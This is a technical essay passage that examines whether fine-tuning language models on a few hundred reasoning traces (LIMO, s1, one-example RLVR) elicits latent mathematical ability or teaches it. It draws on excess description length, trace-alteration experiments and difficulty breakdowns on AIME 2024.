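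In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) measure how many bits a prompt or a fine-tuning run saves on new answers. They attribute part of the saving to "prior repair", a correction to the model's general expectations about what answers look like. Even examples that contain no information about a question can provide this correction, which they suggest is why worked examples with random labels still help.

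A large gain on rare questions can also look small in an average. If tabulating small cases saves 50 bits on a solution but applies to only 2% of problems, it saves an average of 1 bit per problem over the whole test.

### Two curves and the experiments behind them

If training elicits a capability, EDL per example should fall from the start as the training set grows, and total EDL should be small for the size of the improvement. If training teaches the capability, EDL per example should rise at first, as in the coupon model.

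With a single training example, the expected EDL is the number of bits that example saves in encoding a new answer. Suppose a new answer takes 8 bits to encode before training, 2 bits after one example and 1 bit after two. The EDL per example then falls from 6 bits with one example to $(8+2)/2-1=4$ bits with two. If a new answer instead takes 8, 7.5 and 6.5 bits, the EDL per example rises from 0.5 to 1.25 bits. The shape of the curve thus depends on how early the gain comes. The difference between the two curves is one of degree, and the observed shape depends partly on where the measurements begin. In the coupon model, even a task with only two concepts has a peak, at about four examples, but measurements starting at ten examples would show only the fall.

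Donoway and colleagues summarize experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, the curves had the predicted shapes, and shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero. When the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, its EDL curve on a related task fell instead of rising, and the information needed dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports the same two patterns on tasks that also include reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. A few bits in a single example were often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

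Because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill, these experiments are good evidence that prior knowledge lowers the number of bits. Inferring prior knowledge from a low number of bits is less reliable, for the same reason that inferring it from a small weight change is. For example, Gröger and colleagues taught a model a random table of first letters, with three possible answers for each of 26 letters. The table contains only about 41 bits, and the model couldn't have known any of them beforehand.

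Elicitation and teaching also differed in when LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning. This happened once the EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit in teaching. The difference is hard to explain, because if adapters can store a couple of bits per parameter, as Tan and colleagues found, they had plenty of unused capacity in the elicitation tasks. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause of these thresholds open.

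### Do bits replace the four senses?

Task complexity combines the prompt sense and half of the weight-space sense by replacing the separate limits on prompt length and the size of a weight change with a single limit on program length. It does not cover the other half of the weight-space sense, which concerns how easily someone can find the weight change.

The sampling sense fits less well. Task complexity doesn't count running time, so a program can draw 64 answers to each question and return the most common one. This adds only a few lines of code and works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model is right in 2% of its attempts and repeats one mistake in half of them, voting fails. Someone then has to pick out a correct attempt for each question, which takes up to 6.6 bits per question when there are 100 attempts. Pass@k doesn't count these bits.

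*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) measures this kind of information. A small model improved its answers by asking a more capable model yes-or-no questions. With at most ten replies per problem, it closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Ten bits per problem is much more help than ten bits for a whole task, just as a new prompt for each question is more help than one prompt for the whole task. Ten bits are enough to specify any AIME answer, so on such a test a few replies per problem could give away the answers instead of bringing out an ability.

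Neither measure identifies a circuit. In Qu's experiments, models that already knew both operations learned to combine them from far fewer examples than models that knew only one. A bit count could reflect that advantage, but finding its source would require testing the two operations separately. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL does not indicate the mechanism, and a low value could equally come from a complete routine that only needed a cue.

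Both measures capture how much someone has to supply, which depends heavily on the choice of task. If the task is only the AIME token game with its original rules, the remainder rule that solves it takes just 56 bytes of plain text. Over a broad set of games, a program that relied on such rules would need a new rule for nearly every game.

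## Fine-tuning on a few hundred reasoning examples: what it shows

Fine-tuning on a few hundred reasoning traces can raise a model's score across a whole exam. In the final version of LIMO, Ye and colleagues trained a model on 800 traces, and its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. They concluded that the model already had the mathematical knowledge it needed and learned from the traces how to use it.

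### The experiments

LIMO started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues collected tens of millions of mathematics problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. From the rest, they kept the 2,125 that a much stronger reasoning model solved in one to three of 32 attempts. Three reasoning models then wrote solutions: DeepSeek's R1, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and QwQ-32B. Ye and colleagues scored the solutions with a formula based on their length and how often they used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", and kept the 800 that scored highest for training. Training went through this set 15 times in batches of 64, or about 190 steps. In the tests, every model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

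The gains extended beyond the AIME. On a 2024 Chinese high-school competition, with the problems in Chinese, the score rose from 27.3% to 84.2%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 48.0% to 70.7%.

For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. The fine-tuned model scored 50% on AIME 2024, or 57% when a program made it continue by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from the same original model but used thousands of traces.

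| Study | Traces | Teacher | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 400 | R1 and two others | 16.5% | 57.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | 800 | R1 and two others | 16.5% | 63.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | 2,000 | R1 and two others | 16.5% | 69.6% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | Gemini | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 4,618 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.7% | 40.0% |
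| Li and colleagues | 17,000 | R1 | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The same starting model scores 10 points higher in one study than in the others. That is only three problems out of 30, so small differences in this table mean little. The gains after training are much too large for such variation to explain.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that 29 traces from R1 are enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the same 32-billion-parameter model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse.

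In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The developers of this small base model had already trained it further on mathematical text. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the score from training on about 1,200 problems. But Wang, Yang and colleagues estimated that only 8.6 points of this gain went beyond correcting the format of the answers.

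### What the starting model contributed

All the SFT results in the table come from one instruction-tuned model. LIMO's hypothesis is about what pretraining puts into a model, but the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the instruction tuning that followed. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same 800 traces would help separate them. The one-problem experiment starts from a base model, but its gain beyond format is much smaller.

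The choice of a Qwen model also matters. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same starting model in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* and note that Qwen models already verify their work and backtrack, while Llama models lack these habits. A few hundred traces might help a model much less if it has to learn the habits from them.

To test how much the starting model contributed, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same traces. They describe its architecture as identical to Qwen2.5's, but its pretraining data contained less high-quality material on mathematics and code. After training, it scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and about 65% on MATH500, compared with 63.3% and 95.6% for LIMO.

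This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the traces don't supply the whole capability, since the same traces produced such different results in the two Qwen models. It resembles the missing control for the password-locked models, which would have been to train models that lack a skill on the same demonstrations. But the two Qwen models also differ in instruction tuning, and Ye and colleagues don't give the older model's score before training, so we don't know how much it gained. The comparison also can't show what the newer model's advantage was. It might have known more theorems, made fewer algebra mistakes, or already solved some of the problems occasionally.

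Model size also made a large difference. With 800 traces, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 68.3%. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 traces made the smaller models better at predicting new traces but not at solving problems. Perhaps they learned mostly the style of such texts.

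The paper suggests that reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models, but larger models may also learn more from each example. To test whether the 32-billion-parameter model benefited only from having more weights to train, the researchers trained it with a rank-1 LoRA that had 0.03% as many trainable parameters, and it still improved substantially. This makes the number of trainable weights an unlikely explanation, but a large model could still be better at learning something new through a small adapter, because the adapter can use the rest of the network.

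### Few examples, many bits

The number of examples a model needs measures how quickly training reaches the behavior. That depends on what the model could do beforehand, but also on how much each example contains and how widely its lesson applies. A chess player who has never heard of castling can learn it from one demonstration and use it in every game afterward. The player already knew how to move a king and a rook, but not that the rules allow this combination. Similarly, in the hypothesis-collapse model from the previous section, one informative example can supply enough bits to settle which of several rules is right.

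Reasoning traces are also very long examples. Suppose 800 traces average 6,000 tokens, and the model needs 0.5 bits to encode each token. Both averages are only illustrative. Together the traces then contain

$$800\times 6{,}000\times 0.5=2{,}400{,}000\ \text{bits},$$

or 300 kilobytes. That is about 550 times the length of the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Even 29 such traces contain 87,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The final answers alone would be tiny by comparison, since 800 integers below 1,000 take about 8,000 bits.

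Most of the 2.4 million bits specify the wording of particular solutions, which is of no use on a new problem. Excess description length subtracts that part. If the model needed 0.47 bits per token on average when it first met each trace, and the trained model needs 0.45 on new traces, the excess is

$$4{,}800{,}000\times(0.47-0.45)=96{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

That is 12 kilobytes, enough for a short handbook on how to approach competition problems. Results from the smaller models in the 29-trace study suggest that some of it would still be about phrasing. The calculation shows that 800 examples can hold more than enough information to teach a new method, though it doesn't show that the traces taught one.

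Even the rank-1 adapter has enough capacity for a good deal of new content. It has roughly 10 million trained parameters, equal to 0.03% of the model's 32 billion. At the couple of bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, it could store about 20 million bits, far more than the traces contain. Its low rank does restrict what kind of change it can make.

The one-problem experiment is stronger evidence for elicitation in this respect, because the model trained on its own solutions rather than a teacher's reasoning. Anyone with the base model could repeat the training using the problem, its answer, the code and a random seed. Excluding standard software, these take up at most a few kilobytes. Choosing the problem from a set of 1,200 adds only about 10 bits.

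Even so, a short training recipe doesn't prove that the skill was already there. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random weights and learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself millions of times. Long computation can build a skill from a very short description. The case for elicitation is stronger when the training is brief and the model already produces some correct solutions, which RLVR requires.

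### Longer answers and readable answers

The traces may only teach the model to write longer answers. A transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, so a longer answer gives it more steps in which to calculate and check. If the model lacked only those extra steps, the capability would also be latent in the prompt sense, provided some instruction could get the model to use them.

Long traces seem to matter. Ye and colleagues also trained the starting model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from the NuminaMath collection, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. Sun and colleagues got worse results with the 1,000 shortest R1 traces in a varied collection than with 1,000 random or long ones.

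Longer output doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In one experiment, Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the reasoning steps from their training traces. The resulting model wrote nine times as many tokens as the starting model and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often. Its average score on four mathematics tests was 53.5%, below the starting model's 56.7%. It solved three more problems than the starting model on AIME 2024, the hardest of the tests, so the extra length may have helped a little there.

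Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the link between length and accuracy that s1 popularized. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens mainly because a low limit cuts the model off before it has finished. Raising the limit restores the model's normal accuracy rather than improving on it. So a graph of accuracy against the token limit shows that the fine-tuned model needs its long answers, but not that the original model would benefit equally from writing longer ones.

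Format explains less here than it did in the one-problem experiment. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already learned to present answers, and more than half of its attempts at the easiest AIME problems were correct and in a form the grader could read. Its MATH500 score was 79.4% in one study and 84.8% in another, so differences in prompts and grading may account for about 5 points on that test. An effect of that size would not explain the 47-point gain on the AIME.

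### Problems the model may have seen

Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, seven months after the AIME 2024, so its training data could have included the problems and their solutions. Ye and colleagues removed problems that overlapped with the tests from their own training set, but they had no control over what the starting model had been trained on. If a model has memorized a published solution, long reasoning may give it more chances to recall the solution and recognize it as right. The latent capability would then be memory of the exam.

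Results on newer tests suggest that memorization isn't the main explanation. The AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5's release, and Ye and colleagues report that the first version of LIMO, trained on 817 traces, scored 44.6% on it, well below the later version's 63.3% on AIME 2024. The gap could reflect contamination, a harder exam or the different training sets. Without the starting model's score on the new exam under the same conditions, we can't say how much fine-tuning raised the score. But 44.6% is far too high for a model that relied on having seen the problems, unless close variants of many of them were already online.

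The teacher models, R1 and QwQ, are a separate source of contamination. They may have been trained on exam problems that the student wasn't, and their traces for related problems could include the solutions. Removing exact overlaps from the training set wouldn't prevent this. But 29 traces seem unlikely to cover much of an exam this way.

### What the teacher's traces supply

Li and colleagues tested which features of a trace matter by altering 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways and training the starting model on each altered set. To test whether correct answers mattered, they also trained it on an equal number of traces that had reached wrong answers. The table shows some of the results. The average covers MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

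| Traces used for training | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits random | 36.7% | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
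| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| Steps inserted throughout | 10.0% | 44.5% |

They conclude that the structure of long reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The results do rule out some things the teacher might have supplied. Traces full of false arithmetic can't have taught the model to calculate, and the word "wait" doesn't trigger long reasoning by itself.

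However, the content of a trace includes its methods as well as its digits. Scrambling every number in a trace doesn't change a sentence such as "let me try small cases and look for a pattern." A trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain a good method and one mistake near the end. If the traces taught methods, the model could still have learned them after most of the content alterations.

The tolerance for random digits also has a statistical explanation. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% of digits are untouched and a random replacement is right one time in ten. Each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will still write the correct one. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely. The collapse to 2.7% in that case shows that the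 model learns from the digits.

The effect of shuffling is harder to interpret. Shuffled traces keep the length and vocabulary of the originals, along with their moments of doubt and checking, so one might expect them to trigger a complete reasoning routine that only needed a cue. But SFT also trains the model to imitate the shuffling, which could have suppressed coherent reasoning that was already latent. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between a model that needs to see coherent traces and one that only needs not to be trained on incoherent ones.

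Training on the polished solutions with the thoughts deleted made the model worse than it had been before training, much as the NuminaMath solutions did. Since correct solutions alone didn't help, the benefit seems to come from the false starts, checks and changes of direction, which ordinary web pages mostly leave out.

Sun and colleagues found that the topic of the traces hardly matters. They trained separate models on traces about algebra, calculus, combinatorics, geometry and other subjects, and the models all scored within about 4 points of 55% on AIME 2024. Training on problems chosen for their similarity to the test gave a score only about 1 point higher than training on a random set. If traces about calculus help as much as traces about geometry, the gain can't consist mainly of facts or techniques from one branch of mathematics.

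The teacher's way of working matters. Fine-tuning on R1's traces worked better than fine-tuning on Gemini's traces for the same 1,000 questions. The fine-tuned models also solved problems much as R1 did. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of their solutions with R1's and rated about half of them almost identical in strategy and the rest mostly similar. The models may have learned R1's strategies from the traces, or these problems may have one natural solution that most strong solvers find. Comparing R1 with a model that had never seen its traces would help distinguish these explanations.

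### Which problems become solvable

Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty, because an overall score can hide different kinds of improvement. The starting model answered the Easy problems correctly in more than half of its attempts. Its average accuracy on the Medium problems rose from about 10% to about 90% after fine-tuning on about 1,000 R1-style traces. Reaching that level required at least 500 traces of normal or greater length.

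Part of this jump comes from how Sun and colleagues defined the levels. They sorted the problems by the performance of six models, including the starting model, LIMO and a version of s1, so a problem that the starting model missed and the fine-tuned ones solved was likely to land in the Medium group. But the models they trained themselves, which were not used in the sorting, also reached about 90% on these problems.

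Models trained on about 1,000 traces had about 25% accuracy on the Hard problems. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of traces and leveled off near 65%, even for a model trained on about a million. Models that used large-scale reinforcement learning or outside tools did better. All the models struggled on the Extremely Hard problems, which required unusual insights.

Sun and colleagues divided two Hard problems into steps and tested each step separately. In a geometry problem about a triangle and a circle, LIMO got the first three steps right in at least seven attempts out of eight, but the last step in only two. Multiplying the four success rates gives

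$$1.00\times0.875\times0.875\times0.25\approx 19\%,$$

and LIMO solved the whole problem in one attempt out of eight, or 12.5%. QwQ-32B managed the last step in seven attempts out of eight and the whole problem in six. On problems like this, the fine-tuned model has a workable plan and most of the skills, but it is unreliable at one step. More traces then help gradually, as practice would.

The other problem is a reason to treat such tests with caution. It calls for the volume of a tetrahedron, and LIMO solved the whole problem once even though it failed to compute that volume in all eight attempts when asked for it separately. Either it found another way to solve the problem or eight attempts were too few to measure the skill.

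The large gain from a few hundred traces therefore comes mainly from problems of medium difficulty, which the starting model rarely solved and which need only a few steps. It is much weaker evidence of what fine-tuning can bring out on harder problems.

### Testing each sense

If the newly solved problems were latent in the sampling sense, the starting model should solve them by valid reasoning within a stated number of attempts. Sun and colleagues made eight attempts per problem, and the starting model failed every time on half of the Medium ones. These failures do not establish that the capability was absent. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time, so the results are about what one would expect if the starting model had roughly that chance on every Medium problem.

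Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, compared with about 22,000 in the opening section's reweighting example. So the gain on the Medium problems could come entirely from making existing solutions more likely. Eight failures are compatible with any success rate up to 31%, so testing this would require sampling the starting model hundreds of times on only the newly solved problems. Someone would also have to check the reasoning, because lucky answers become common on the AIME with that many samples.

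Yue and colleagues did sample at that scale, but the trace-trained model in their study had received far more training, so it is still unclear whether a few hundred traces can extend the effective support. The answer may also depend on which behavior one counts. If the starting model solves a problem by a short route in 2% of its attempts but almost never writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning with checks and corrections, its effective support includes the solution but not the long reasoning.

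Testing the prompt sense requires a prompted control, in which the original model gets one fixed prompt, chosen using other problems, and uses as many tokens as the fine-tuned model. Ye and colleagues gave both models the same limit of 32,768 tokens, but a model can stop before it reaches the limit. If the original stops after 1,000 tokens and the fine-tuned model after 12,000, a fairer comparison would make the original continue, or take a majority vote over 12 of its answers.

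The obvious prompt to try is a few of the traces themselves. Five would take about 30,000 tokens, which fits in many models' context windows. But *From Harm to Help* (2025) finds that reasoning demonstrations in a prompt can make reasoning models perform worse. When a demonstration resembles the question, a model may copy its steps and even its conclusion. In other cases, the model fails to apply a useful idea from the demonstration to the new problem. If this prompted control failed, the traces might have distracted the model, and the capability could still be latent in the prompt sense. The control would also need to include instructions and short openings, like the "Alright" that recovered about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning on the AIME.

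To test the circuit sense, researchers can remove the parts for planning, checking or backtracking that the starting model already had, and see whether the fine-tuned model loses its gain on reasoning but keeps its other abilities. LIMO and s1 report only what their models write, so neither includes this test. Ward and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's traces reuses a backtracking direction that its starting model already had, but Venhoff and colleagues could recover little of the gain from such training by steering. Both studies used heavily trained models, so they don't show how much fine-tuning on a few hundred traces relies on existing parts. The comparison between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 is suggestive, because a model that already had the parts should learn faster, but better general knowledge would have the same effect.

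These results most directly support latency in the weight-space sense. LIMO took about 190 training steps, and the rank-1 adapter in the 29-trace study is small by most standards. Li and colleagues found that a rank-64 LoRA, with fewer than 5% of the parameters, did about as well as full fine-tuning. With 7,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.3% for full fine-tuning. With 17,000 traces, both scored 33.3%. These measurements show that a few training steps or a low-rank update can be enough to get from the original model to the fine-tuned one. As with the successful fine-tuning in the opening example, they don't show whether the original could already reason in the way the traces do.

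A small update isn't enough for every model. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti used RLVR to train models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on a single GPU for less than a day. Rank-8 adapters consistently failed to bring out the intended reasoning, and success depended on both the adapter's capacity and the starting model. Small models may need larger changes because they have more to learn. However, training was so short that longer training might have found small changes that worked.

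### Two objections to the superficial view

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that reasoning kept improving over thousands of examples instead of leveling off after a few. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that reaching one score on a task may take very little additional information, while reaching a higher one may take an enormous amount. Their definition therefore includes a target score, and slow improvement near the top doesn't refute the claim that reaching a good score takes little additional information.

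The reply is right about what the results imply, but it weakens the hypothesis, because almost any pretrained model can reach some score on some task with little help. To make a claim worth testing, supporters have to say in advance which score and how much help they mean. On AIME, for example, a few hundred traces are enough to reach 90% on the Medium problems, but a million aren't enough to reach 90% on the Hard problems.

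The two sides also disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. In a later summary, Raghavendra writes that a little SFT gives a base model the style of multistep reasoning and with it "the ability to do reasoning", though the results may not be correct. More SFT still helps, but each improvement takes more of it than the last. A supporter of LIMO could accept all of this but say that fine-tuning "brings out" the ability, where Raghavendra says that it imparts it.

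Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a pretrained model can show after training only its output layer, which turns the final activations into token scores. Training only this layer wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is not purely superficial.

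Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that retraining only the output layer is a poor way to adapt a model. On GSM8K, doing this to Olmo3-7B produced longer and less accurate programs than others they had found. They see no reason to limit superficial changes to what the final layer can read off in one linear step. This is a fair criticism of the definition, since a short prompt changes what happens in every layer and can achieve more. But the experiment still tests a narrower claim, that fine-tuning only changes which words the model uses to express a result it has already computed. If that were true, retraining the output layer should have captured most of the gain. On GSM8K it didn't, so for reasoning the useful changes have to affect the computation before the choice of words.
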